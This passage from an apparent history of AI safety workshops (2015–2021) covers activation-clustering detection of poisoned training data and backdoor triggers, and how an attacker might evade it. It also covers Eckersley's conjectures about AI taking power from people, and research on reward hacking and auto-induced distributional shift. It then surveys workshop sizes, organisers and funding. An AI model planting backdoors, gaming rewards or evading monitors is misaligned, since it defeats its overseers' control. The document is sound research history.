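The last step is necessary because the sorting always produces two clusters, even from clean data. A quick check is to compare their sizes. In the experiments, clean data split fairly evenly, or 70 to 30 at worst, while data with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. A slower but more reliable check is to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and see how it labels those examples. Let $l$ be the number that get their original label and $p$ the number that get the most common other label. The cluster counts as poisoned if

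$$\frac{l}{p} < 1$$

In one test on handwritten digits, the poisoned examples were 9s with a few altered pixels, labeled as 0s. The new network classified 90% of them as 9s and only 1% as 0s, which gives a score of about 0.01, compared with about 15 for clean 0s.

With 10% of the digits poisoned, the clustering separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the images themselves, without the activations, was 58.6% accurate. In a test on film reviews, Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to some positive reviews and labelled them negative, and the method found every one. To repair a network, they corrected the labels of the poisoned examples and trained it on them for 14 more passes. Retraining from scratch took 80 passes through all the data.

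An attacker who knew about the method could try to make poisoned images that produce the same activations as real speed limit signs. Chen and colleagues thought this would be hard for someone who doesn't know how the network will be built, but they wanted more work on it. The method also needs the training data, so someone who has only downloaded a finished network can't use it.

### An argument against utility functions

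Another candidate for the Honolulu award was an invited talk on moral philosophy. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argued that a machine making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict mathematical sense. Eckersley worked at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

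A utility function ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best. Philosophers have proved that no such ranking can satisfy certain sets of moral principles, even when each principle seems hard to deny. Eckersley's simplest example comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The numbers here are invented, and any welfare above zero means a life worth living.

| World | People | Welfare of each |
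|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 100 |
| B | The same million, plus 999 million others | 101 for the million, 1 for the others |
| C | 1 billion | 2 |
| D | 1 billion | 3 |

The principles compare these worlds as follows:

- B is no worse than A, because the first million are happier and the others have lives worth living.
- C is at least as good as B, because it is equal and almost everyone is better off.
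- D is better than C, because everyone is happier.
- A is at least as good as D, because a million wonderful lives are worth at least as much as any number of lives barely worth living.

Together these imply that A is better than itself, so anyone who writes a utility function has to break one of the principles, knowingly or not.

Having the machine learn its goal from people doesn't avoid this. If people compared these four worlds in pairs, as they compared clips for Christiano and colleagues, they might well give all four of the answers above, and no set of scores can match all four. Eckersley also thought it would be irresponsible to choose a principle to give up, because nobody agrees on which one.

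Eckersley proposed making the machine uncertain about its goal. One way is to let it judge that two outcomes can't be compared, which it must do for at least two of the comparisons in the loop. If it accepted the first three, they would imply that D is better than A, so it couldn't treat the fourth as undecided.

The other way is to give each comparison a probability. In any consistent ranking, at least one of the four comparisons must fail, so the probabilities of failure add up to at least 1. One of them must then be at least 25%. For a loop of $n$ comparisons, the machine must give at least one of them a probability of failure of

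$$\frac{1}{n}$$

or more. A machine like this could act when one option is clearly the most likely to be best, and otherwise ask a person.

The theorems are sound, but it isn't obvious how much they matter in practice, because few machines choose between populations of different sizes. Eckersley replied that a system for allocating doctors' time already affects how long people live and whether they have children, and that similar conflicts probably arise between goals such as freedom and fairness. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't prove it.

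Eckersley's paper credits Bostrom, Tegmark and others with the worry that a machine with almost any goal would try to take power away from people. It ends with two conjectures about this worry. The first is that powerful agents whose goals are open-ended and certain will almost always try to do this. The second is that agents with uncertain goals will not, unless the people are a probable threat to "a wide range of objectives". This exception may be too large, because people who can switch a machine off threaten nearly any goal it might turn out to have.

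### Alignment among the engineers

Eckersley's talk was one of several on alignment at these workshops. A session in Macao on the safety of reinforcement learning returned to the problem of the robot and the vase. Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalising an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase is penalised under this rule because no later action can restore it. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli presented another approach, called conservative agency. Tom Everitt and colleagues drew diagrams of the incentives in several proposals for making AGI safe.

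A separate session in Macao covered value alignment, ethics and bias. The 2020 edition had a session on "value-aligned learning". There, according to dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2020*, Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan discussed robots that misjudge which options a person had. For instance, someone who drinks tea because the coffee has run out hasn't shown that they prefer tea.

AISafety had planned its 2020 edition for July in Yokohama, but the workshop met online in January 2021 after IJCAI moved to that date. The papers still came out on schedule in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020* (Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues, 2020), six months before the workshop.

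SafeAI and AISafety published formal proceedings, unlike most machine learning workshops. The organizers of SafeAI's New York meeting promised each paper two or three reviewers and permanent publication, and they welcomed papers that AAAI had rejected.

### A map of AI safety

The organisers wanted a shared overview of the field because so many kinds of paper were called AI safety. They began the AI Safety Landscape project in Macao, where it took up the whole second day, according to the University of York's *AI Safety 2019*. They held another meeting at Bloomberg's offices in New York on 6 February 2020, the day before SafeAI.

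Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020), in *AI Safety Landscape*, said the aim was to agree on terms, the parts of the field and what was missing from each part. They had in mind an interactive online guide that would show different things to researchers, engineers and regulators, and might later lead to technical standards. Participants in New York thought the draft categories left out policy and governance, and wondered whether ethics should have its own category.

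They also discussed whether AGI belonged on the map. The argument for including it was that some of its problems, such as value alignment and explaining a system's decisions, already exist in a milder form. The argument against was that AGI was still hypothetical, and that some of its problems would not appear until systems were much more powerful, so they were less relevant to engineers and regulators. A regulator approving a car in 2020 did not need a theory of AGI, but a map of the whole field without AGI would have omitted much of the work presented at the same workshops.

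Espinoza and colleagues hoped to build on existing maps of the field. One was DeepMind's, which divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance. Machine learning researchers had already used that division to organise a workshop of their own.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

*Safe Machine Learning* took place at ICLR in New Orleans in May 2019. Its organisers planned the day so that researchers on near-term and long-term safety would hear each other. They took the three headings from a 2018 article by Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind. The second column here roughly follows ICLR's definitions of the headings, and the third applies them to the office-cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems*.

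| Heading | Meaning | If it is missing | Topics at the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Defining the system's purpose | The robot covers its camera so that it sees no mess | Reward hacking, side effects, fairness |
| Robustness | Designing the system to withstand disturbances | The robot works in an office but ruins a factory floor | Adaptation, verification, worst cases, safe exploration |
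| Assurance | Monitoring, understanding and controlling the system | Nobody notices the damage, or nobody can stop the robot | Interpretability, monitoring, privacy, interruption |

The headings group problems by what has gone wrong, regardless of how capable the system is. A hiring program that repeats old prejudices and a superintelligent machine with the wrong goal both come under specification, so the two groups of researchers had a reason to attend the same session. The categories overlap more than the table suggests. For example, a backdoor is a robustness problem for whoever designs the network, but finding one is an assurance problem.

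Each heading had an invited talk and a shorter one on a submitted paper. Under robustness, Ian Goodfellow argued for defences that change over time and asked researchers to look beyond tiny changes to an image. This was consistent with his doubts in Long Beach, since a real attacker can use a sticker as easily as a few pixels. Avraham Ruderman presented a search for situations in which a trained agent does surprisingly badly, which found simple mazes where the agent never reached the goal. Under assurance, Cynthia Rudin argued that a model people can understand need not be less accurate. In Montreal, LeCun and Liang had disagreed about the value of such models.

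One panel discussed how the two kinds of safety overlap. According to Krakovna, its main conclusion was that progress on interpretability would help with every safety problem. But the panel also warned that solutions to near-term problems might not carry over to long-term ones. For instance, a filter that blocks known ways of cheating in a video game might be adequate for the game, but it would be no use against a system that could find ways of cheating its designers hadn't thought of. The case for joint workshops depends partly on such solutions carrying over. Even if they don't, researchers can still share definitions, tests and ways of looking inside a model.

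A second panel recommended harder tests for value alignment, such as having an agent build something in Minecraft without disturbing what was already there. The panel also wanted better cybersecurity and more help from social scientists in defining fairness.

### The robot that wakes its owner

David Krueger's specification talk was about systems that make their task easier instead of getting better at it. Krakovna gives the example of a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. Suppose the owner wants coffee on half of all mornings, but nearly always after a bad night. The robot can wake the owner at five, predict coffee, and be right almost every time without learning anything about the owner's tastes.

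*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a later version of the work, used a news site as its main example. The site's recommender predicts what people will click. It can improve its results by making better predictions or by changing readers so that they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues showed that the recommender can still change readers when it is designed to optimize only for the next click. A designer might expect that design to prevent this, because changing readers improves predictions only later.

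They tested it with a game in which an agent plays against its own past self. In each round it either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on what it did in the round before:

| | It defected last time | It cooperated last time |
|---|---|---|
| It defects now | −½ | ½ |
| It cooperates now | −1 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a whole point in the next round, so an agent that cares only about the present should defect. Cooperating fails the test because it means the agent is giving up points now to change its future situation, which its designers didn't want. Simple learning methods defected and so passed.

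The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method trains many agents at once and, at intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. An agent that always cooperates scores 0 in each round, while one that always defects scores −½, so the method keeps copying the cooperators. Each agent still learns only from its immediate reward, but selection favours agents whose past actions led to higher rewards. With large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating, even though the designers hadn't changed the reward.

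Krueger and colleagues found that a simpler method, Q-learning, could also fail, even without any selection between agents. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so it tended to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards were higher. It then attributed those higher rewards to its current action instead of the previous one.

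They proposed a fix called context swapping, which moves the agents between copies of the game. An agent that cooperates then loses half a point, and the agent that takes its place gets the benefit. This mostly brought cooperation down to normal levels, although with only ten agents it sometimes stayed as high as 20%.

Krueger and colleagues then tried the fix, context swapping, in a simple simulation of a news site, where it didn't work. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests faster and further, and the readership usually shrank to a single type of person. Because the simulation was built so that recommendations change readers, it can't be used to measure how much real news sites do this. It does show that a choice engineers make to speed up training can affect which methods a system uses to reach its goal. The result also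 supports the panel's warning, because the fix didn't carry over from a two-action game to a toy news site, and the gap between a toy news site and an advanced system is much larger.

Other papers at the workshop tested ideas that had begun as theory. Ryan Carey ran one of the first experiments on quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor had proposed in Phoenix. Carey altered three standard tasks, including a pinball game, so that the reward the agent saw differed from the true one. On all three, the quantilizer earned more of the true reward than an ordinary learning agent or one that imitated examples. Zachary Kenton and colleagues studied agents that had learned to avoid disasters in a few small grid worlds and then moved to new ones. Combining several models helped, as did training a separate model to recognise disasters and block the actions leading to them. The second method resembles intrinsic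 fear, which Lipton and colleagues had presented in Barcelona.

### Uncertainty and decisions

The other machine learning workshops of 2019 were narrower. In June, the organisers of *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* at ICML asked how a network can detect inputs unlike its training data. In their example, a network trained to read handwritten digits is given a picture of a cat and classifies it as a digit with high confidence.

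Much of the workshop was about calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. A doctor can then decide to check every answer with confidence below, say, 95%. But calibration is an average over many answers. A model that gives 1,000 answers with 99% confidence and gets ten wrong is perfectly calibrated, even if all ten mistakes concern the same rare disease.

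*Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* had covered these subjects under the names "robustness" and "awareness". The ICML organisers kept them and left out human values. The work still bears on alignment, because in the off-switch game a robot defers to people only if it accounts for the chance that it is wrong. This connection does not appear in the call for papers, though, and a researcher could easily have spent the day there without hearing of it.

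In December, *Safety and Robustness in Decision Making* met at NeurIPS. Its organisers were interested in how to guarantee that systems such as cars, power networks and medical software act safely despite noise, change and mistaken models. Several talks were about using old records to judge a new way of making decisions, since a hospital, for example, can't try an untested treatment plan just to see what happens.

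One speaker, from Cornell, explained why this gets harder as the number of decisions grows. Suppose a new plan agrees with what doctors actually did half the time. After one decision, half the records show what the plan would have done. After ten decisions, only

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}024}$$

of them do, so a hospital with 10,000 patients has about ten relevant cases. The Cornell speaker presented a way to get the most out of such data, but also said that some problems of this kind are impossible to solve. A speaker from Harvard suggested finding several plans that the data can't tell apart and letting experts choose between them.

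Two other talks came closer to alignment. A speaker from the University of Texas discussed robots that learn by imitating people when nobody has specified the reward those people are pursuing. A speaker from the Technion in Israel proposed that a robot first produce a series of pictures of its planned actions, so that a person can review them and step in. This safeguard works only if the robot's actions match the pictures.

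### Cooperation

Cooperation was a new workshop subject at NeurIPS in 2020. The *Cooperative AI* workshop met online on 12 December. Yoram Bachrach of DeepMind and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto opened it. In NeurIPS's *CoopAI2020*, the organisers defined cooperation problems as those in which agents look for ways to jointly improve their welfare. Their examples ranged from driving on a motorway to disarmament and climate change.

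Cooperation is a different problem from alignment, because machines that do what their owners want can still get in each other's way. For example, two self-driving cars may reach a narrow bridge from opposite sides. If each gains by going first, both may drive on and meet in the middle, although both owners would be better off if one waited. Making each car more obedient wouldn't help, because the cars need some way to communicate or a rule they both trust. Cooperation can also hurt people outside the group, as when two pricing programs learn to keep prices high.

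Some of the alignment researchers from earlier workshops took part anyway. The posters listed on *Workshop papers* include one by Pedro Freire, Adam Gleave, Sam Toyer and Stuart Russell on simple tests for methods that learn rewards from people. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan had one on how a machine can work out what people want when they don't act rationally. Another poster was about a program that plays the board game Diplomacy as well as people do.

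## How large were the workshops, and how much of their work concerned advanced AI?

The workshops were small. Those with known paper counts had between 11 and 35 papers each, and only one seems to have a published attendance figure, of about 100 people. Papers on advanced AI were usually a minority, but estimates of their share depend a lot on who counts them and how.

### What counts as a paper

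Here, a paper is a written submission that the organisers accepted for a talk or a poster. Keynotes, panels and invited talks don't count.

The sources differ slightly on SafeAI's first meeting, in January 2019. *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference* (Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues, 2019) gives 33 submissions, 12 full papers and 10 short papers for posters, for a total of 22 papers. CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) also gives 22. The published volume has 22 items too, according to dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* (2019), but they include Peter Eckersley's invited talk and only nine posters, so one poster was probably left out. Barash and colleagues also put the acceptance rate for full papers at 39%, although 12 out of 33 is 36%. They may have counted Eckersley's talk as a thirteenth paper, which would give 39%.

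The Future of Life Institute's programme for the 2016 ethics workshop in Phoenix has seven talks and six posters, but dblp lists only 11 papers because the proceedings volume leaves out the talks by Joanna Bryson and Toby Walsh. Albrecht and colleagues describe all seven talks as contributed, so the table below gives 13.

SafeAI's second meeting received 45 submissions, of which the organisers accepted 13 as full papers, 15 as posters and two as talks (Bang, Barash and colleagues, 2020, *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program*). The table leaves out the two talks because, according to AAAI, people could propose a SafeAI talk the previous year with an abstract of up to one page.

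A blank means that the programmes, proceedings and reports named here give no figure.

| Date | Meeting | Submissions | Papers | Attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Jan 2015 | AI and Ethics, AAAI | | 14 | | dblp |
| 10 Dec 2015 | Algorithms Among Us, NIPS (symposium) | | | | |
| 13 Feb 2016 | AI, Ethics and Society, AAAI | | 13 | | Albrecht and colleagues |
| 23 June 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML | | | | |
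| 9 July 2016 | Ethics for Artificial Intelligence, IJCAI | | 11 talks | | University of Oxford |
| 9 Dec 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, NIPS | | 29 | | CSER |
| 4 Feb 2017 | AI, Ethics and Society, AAAI | | | | |
| Aug 2017 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML | | | | |
| 9 Dec 2017 | Aligned Artificial Intelligence, NIPS | | | | |
| 2018 | Deep learning for safety-critical engineering, ICML and IJCAI | | | | |
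| Dec 2018 | Security in Machine Learning, NeurIPS | | | | |
| 27 Jan 2019 | SafeAI, AAAI | 33 | 22 | | Barash and colleagues |
| 6 May 2019 | Safe Machine Learning, ICLR | | 35 | about 100 | Krakovna |
| June 2019 | Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning, ICML | | | | |
| 11–12 Aug 2019 | AISafety, IJCAI | | 20 | | dblp |
| Dec 2019 | Safety and Robustness in Decision Making, NeurIPS | | | | |
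| 7 Feb 2020 | SafeAI, AAAI | 45 | 28 | | Bang and colleagues |
| 12 Dec 2020 | Cooperative AI, NeurIPS | | | | |
| Jan 2021 | AISafety 2020, IJCAI | | | | |

The 11 talks at IJCAI in 2016 may include some invited ones, since the programme doesn't separate them.

The ethics workshop in Phoenix was about average in size for its conference. Albrecht and colleagues report 12 papers at that year's poker workshop and 15 at one on hard logic problems. SafeAI was larger than some other workshops at its conference. In 2020 it received 45 submissions, while a workshop on AI in connected devices received 24 and one on team sports had ten papers. Safety was a small part of the conference, but SafeAI was not unusually small for a workshop.

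### Why attendance is poorly recorded

AAAI said that its workshops in 2016 and 2017 had 25 to 65 people each, but this probably wasn't a count of attendance. Its announcement for 2019, made before anyone had attended, gave the same range as the size to which it generally limited a workshop. The limit wasn't strict, since Barash and colleagues report that a 2019 workshop on dialogue systems had about 80 people registered in advance and more who joined on site.

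Authors need a record of their papers for their careers, and organisers like to show that they were selective, but neither had much reason to count attendance more carefully. SafeAI's organisers reported their acceptance rates in both 2019 and 2020 but left out attendance. AAAI required a report from each workshop in 2020, but Bang and colleagues note that some workshops, including those on cybersecurity, education and learning from graphs, never sent one.

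Attendance is also hard to define, because people move between workshops during the day. A room with 60 people in it at any moment could have held the same 60 all day, or 240 who each stayed for a quarter of the day. Viktoriya Krakovna's figure of about 100 at ICLR could be the number present at one time or the total over the day.

Room capacity gives only an upper limit on attendance, which may have been much lower. At NIPS in 2015, the symposium space held about 1,200 people, and about 600 attended the symposium on brains and machines. If the 1,200 covered all three rooms, at most about 600 people at a time could have been at the other two symposia combined, including *Algorithms Among Us*.

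Krakovna wrote that several popular workshops at NIPS that year were standing room only, and arrived half an hour early at one to get a place on the floor. Enough people came to fill the rooms, but this account doesn't show how many others left because they couldn't get in.

Registration is better evidence of interest when people have to pay for it, as they did at AAAI, which charged separately for workshops. But some people register and don't come, and when places are limited, registrations don't show how many more people wanted to attend. The first AIES conference sold out at more than 300 people in 2018, so that figure depended on the number of places as well as on demand.

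### What counts as concerned with advanced AI

In the counts below, a paper concerns advanced AI if its title is about machines much more capable than those of the time, or about a problem researchers usually class as long-term safety or value alignment, such as reward hacking or resistance to shutdown. Technical terms have their usual meaning in the field, so *Corrigibility* counts even though most readers wouldn't know the word. Papers on how a robot should behave ethically count only if they meet this rule.

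The rule counts papers about advanced AI whether or not they express worry about it. Walsh's *Why the Technological Singularity May Never Happen* counts because it is about superintelligent machines, even though Walsh argues against an intelligence explosion.

At AAAI in 2015, four of the 14 titles clearly concern advanced AI: those by Nate Soares and others, Max Tegmark, Stuart Armstrong and Bill Hibbard. Two more are doubtful. Kaj Sotala's *Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI* could be about self-driving cars, and Miles Brundage's paper on the future of work could be about AI of almost any ability. Sotala's paper is actually about how a machine might learn concepts such as well-being, while Brundage's is about jobs and leisure. Counting Sotala's paper but not Brundage's gives five of 14, or 36%.

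Four other workshops have full lists of titles, so the same rule can be applied to them.

| Workshop | Papers | Clear from the title | Including doubtful titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI ethics, 2015 | 14 | 4 (29%) | 6 (43%) |
| AAAI ethics, 2016 | 13 | 7 (54%) | 8 (62%) |
| IJCAI ethics, 2016 | 11 | 4 (36%) | 5 (45%) |
| SafeAI, 2019 | 21 | 2 (10%) | 6 (29%) |
| AISafety, 2019 | 20 | 4 (20%) | 7 (35%) |

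(SafeAI has 21 here because only the papers in the published volume have titles to check.)

The doubtful titles matter most in 2019. Sandhya Saisubramanian and Shlomo Zilberstein wrote about the negative side effects of planning with simplified models, which is a problem for existing planners as well as future ones. Gopal Sarma, Adam Safron and Nick Hay mentioned only "AI Safety" in their title, but the organisers put their paper in a session on AGI. Three of the Macao papers were about side effects or corrupted rewards, and counting all such papers as long-term work gives a share nearly twice as high as counting none.

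A smaller share of papers clearly concerned advanced AI at the two safety workshops of 2019 (6 of 41, or 15%) than at the three ethics workshops (15 of 38, or 39%). If papers with doubtful titles are included, the shares are 32% and 50%.

The number of papers on advanced AI hardly changed, though. Each workshop had between five and eight, including the doubtful ones. Their share was lower mainly because there were more papers on other subjects, such as self-driving cars, privacy and adversarial examples. The organisers still asked for long-term work. The topics that AAAI listed for SafeAI in 2019 included corrigibility, reward hacking and the safety of AGI. But the organisers also asked for work on certification, system architectures and experience from industry, and engineers submitted it.

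These are still different kinds of workshop, so the figures can't show that the people who wrote about superintelligence in 2016 had lost interest by 2019. Some may have sent their papers elsewhere.

### Why Austin and New Orleans can't show a decline

Comparing the 2015 workshop in Austin with the 2019 ICLR workshop in New Orleans is even less reliable. In Austin, five of 14 papers (36%) concerned advanced AI. In New Orleans, Krakovna, who helped to organise the workshop, classed five of 35 papers (14%) as long-term safety or value alignment.

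The difference could be partly luck. Imagine shuffling all 49 papers and dealing 14 of them to Austin. Ten of the 49 concern advanced AI, and the chance that Austin would get at least five of those is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10} \frac{\binom{14}{k}\binom{35}{10-k}}{\binom{49}{10}} \approx 0.10$$

A gap this large in Austin's favour would therefore appear about one time in ten even if the two workshops attracted the same mix of work.

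But the Austin and New Orleans workshops drew different papers. Adversarial examples were a popular subject at ICLR, a conference about neural networks. Krakovna reports that half of the near-term submissions were about them, as were 14 of the accepted papers. None of the Austin titles mentions them. Without those 14 papers, the long-term share in New Orleans would be five of 21, or 24%. The organisers had also asked for work on different subjects, ethics in Austin and safe machine learning in New Orleans. The ethics theme brought in papers on lying and teaching.

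The largest problem may be that different people classified the papers in different ways. Krakovna knew what the New Orleans papers contained, and the rule above goes mostly by titles. The five that Krakovna counted show how much this matters:

- Ryan Carey's paper on quantilization and specification gaming clearly qualifies by its title.
- David Krueger and colleagues' paper on "hidden incentives for distributional shift" is doubtful.
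- Zachary Kenton and colleagues' title mentions only "safety-critical reinforcement learning", which could mean a factory robot.
- Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* presents an agent that avoids traps by handing some of its decisions to an adviser. The title gives no sign of advanced AI.
- Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory markets for AI safety* proposes that AI developers buy regulation from private firms that a government oversees. That could apply to any AI company.

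Judged by title, only one or two of these five would count. If none of the other 30 titles qualified, the share would be 3% or 6% instead of 14%. Changing the classifier can change a single workshop's result more than twofold, about as much as the difference between Austin and New Orleans.

A fair test would require one person to read all the papers from a series that kept the same name, organisers and call for papers over several years. Of the series in the table, only SafeAI comes close, but it began only in 2019.

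### Did the safety workshops outgrow their conferences?

On the whole, there is no sign that the workshops kept pace with the conferences, which were growing very fast. *A Summary of the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Koenig, Bonet and colleagues, 2015) reports that AAAI received 1,991 submissions for its 2015 meeting, 40% more than the previous record, set the year before. It accepted 539, about 38 for every paper at the ethics workshop. By Krakovna's figures, NIPS grew from almost 4,000 people in 2015 to almost 6,000 in 2016.

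The number of safety meetings didn't keep up with conference attendance. Across the four conferences, the table lists two in 2015, four in 2016, three in 2017, two in 2018, four in 2019 and two in 2020, or three if the delayed AISafety workshop counts. NIPS hosted one every year, even in 2016, when its attendance rose by about half.

SafeAI is the best case for a direct comparison because its organisers reported submissions every year. Its submissions rose by 36%, from 33 in 2019 to 45 in 2020. Over the same year, the number of workshops at AAAI rose by 44%, from 16 to 23, after staying between 15 and 17 from 2015 to 2017. SafeAI did not grow further in 2021. *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) reports 44 submissions for the third meeting, held online because of the pandemic. The organisers accepted 13 full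 papers, as in 2020, but fewer posters.

A broader definition of safety would add more workshops. Krakovna described two other events at NIPS in 2016, a symposium on machine learning and the law and a workshop on interpretable models, as about near-term safety. At AAAI in 2019, the workshops on cybersecurity, dependable machine learning and the interpretability of neural networks could be counted along with SafeAI, making four of 16. In 2020, the count could include a workshop on privacy instead of the one on interpretability, making four of 23. The share still falls, from 25% to 17%.

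However, the number of workshops is a crude measure of interest. A conference has a limited number of rooms, so a subject can attract many more people without getting a second workshop. Counting workshops also misses interest elsewhere in the programme, such as the AAAI 2015 debate on autonomous weapons and tutorial on technological unemployment that Koenig and colleagues mention.

The clearest growth came when the AAAI ethics series became a conference. The workshop had 13 papers in 2016. In 2018, AIES accepted 61 of 162 submissions (38%), according to figures published with the *Proceedings of the 2019 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*. That is nearly five times as many papers. Some of the increase must have come from the change of format and the wider range of fields that AIES invited. But the increase suggests that the workshops' small size understated how many people wanted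 to write about the ethics and safety of AI.

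## Who organised the workshops, and who paid?

Thirteen people organised the five safety meetings that NIPS and ICML hosted from 2015 to 2017, and five of the thirteen organised more than one. Four had grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which also sponsored some of the meetings. CSER in Cambridge and Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, also provided money. The few published amounts for individual workshops are small.

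### The regulars

Toby Walsh led the AAAI ethics series. He edited the papers from Austin, chaired the Phoenix workshop and hosted the website for the *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* in San Francisco.

Adrian Weller of Cambridge helped to organise the 2015 NIPS symposium and all three *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* workshops. *SafeML ICLR 2019*, the announcement of the *Safe Machine Learning* workshop, also lists Weller as a committee member. Jacob Steinhardt helped to organise the three reliability workshops and *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*. Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined the organisers for the second reliability workshop and the next two meetings.

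Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was less visible but worked with more of the groups. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), Mallah was then a volunteer with a full-time job at a software company, but still went to nearly a dozen AI conferences and workshops that year. Mallah helped set up the NIPS symposium, put together the afternoon programme in Phoenix, and later co-organised SafeAI and AISafety.

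The table covers eight meetings outside AAAI.

| Meeting | Organisers | Also organised another of the eight | Led a 2015 FLI grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms Among Us, NIPS 2015 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Reliable Machine Learning, ICML 2016 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Ethics for AI, IJCAI 2016 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Reliable Machine Learning, NIPS 2016 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Reliable Machine Learning, ICML 2017 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Aligned AI, NIPS 2017 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
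| Safe Machine Learning, ICLR 2019 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| AISafety, IJCAI 2019 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Thirty-two people filled the 43 organising roles at these meetings. Only Weller, Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell, Percy Liang and David Duvenaud served more than once, and together they held 16 of the roles. Fourteen of those 16 were at the four ICML and NIPS workshops of 2016 and 2017, which had 20 organising roles in total.

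If AAAI is included, at least five more people served more than once: Walsh, Mallah, Huáscar Espinoza, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Hernández-Orallo. The last three worked on both SafeAI and AISafety. Ó hÉigeartaigh was at Cambridge, and CSER sponsored AISafety in 2019.

Of the 32 people, 23 worked at universities, five at companies and four at other institutes. All five company employees served in 2019. Four worked at DeepMind and one at Thales, a French defence and electronics company. Some connections don't show up in these categories. For example, Viktoriya Krakovna is counted here as a DeepMind employee but had also co-founded FLI.

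### Elon Musk's $10 million

In January 2015, FLI held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and FLI, paid for all of it. Elon Musk then promised FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and FLI used about $6 million of this to start a grants competition.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), applicants for its project grants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words and a rough budget. A panel invited the most promising applicants to write full proposals of up to 15 pages. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists ranked them.

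The Future of Life Institute (FLI) would not fund work that only made AI more capable. It gave priority to research that would help keep AI safe even if AI became far more capable than it was then. Work on near-term problems could qualify if it was likely to be a first step towards solving long-term ones. FLI's *An International Request for Proposals* also warned researchers against "fishing for money" by relabelling their existing work.

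Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how its staff read the applications, decided that $6 million would leave good ones unfunded, and added $1,186,000. The extra money also let FLI fund one-year and two-year projects and still use its whole budget, which it couldn't otherwise have done because it had to spend Musk's money evenly over three years.

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose 37 teams to fund from nearly 300 applicants, according to its announcement *$11M AI safety research program launched*. FLI's annual report puts the total awarded at $7.1 million, while its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts it at $6.5 million. The awards listed in the annual report add up to $6.7 million. The largest, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy.

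FLI did not require grantees to organise workshops. They could spend project money on one, as they could on salaries or travel, and FLI invited applicants to include events among the things they planned to produce. It also made four grants for conferences and education, worth about $449,000 or 7% of the total:

- The Hastings Center's workshops for machine ethics and value alignment researchers ($180,000).
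- A workshop to teach reasoning skills to 45 AI students ($111,757).
- Steinhardt's summer programme for gifted high school students ($88,050).
- A one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work ($69,000).

None of these was for a workshop at AAAI, IJCAI, ICML or NIPS.

The research grants probably had more influence on the workshops. Tom Dietterich received $200,000 to study how an AI system can act carefully when it meets something its designers didn't foresee. Liang received $255,160, partly for work on systems that can tell when their assumptions no longer hold. Less than a year later, Dietterich and Liang helped organise an ICML workshop on much the same problems, along with Steinhardt and Weller, who also had FLI grants. The other two organisers worked at MIRI, which had received $250,000 for research on aligning superintelligent systems.

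Many of the people who gave and received this money already knew each other. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was a friend and former colleague of one of the people deciding on its contribution. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy was then part of. Open Philanthropy still thought the review panel had judged proposals on their quality, without favouring mainstream academics or established safety researchers. It was less happy that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, and that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

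### Paying for the meetings

FLI co-sponsored the NIPS symposium in 2015, but probably didn't spend much on it. By its own figures, FLI spent $2.9 million that year, of which 5%, or about $145,000, went on conferences. Most of that was for its Puerto Rico conference.

FLI also supplied speakers. In Phoenix, its grantees gave about a dozen short talks, which filled most of the afternoon. The NIPS organisers planned to invite grantees to contribute to a poster session, according to Conn.

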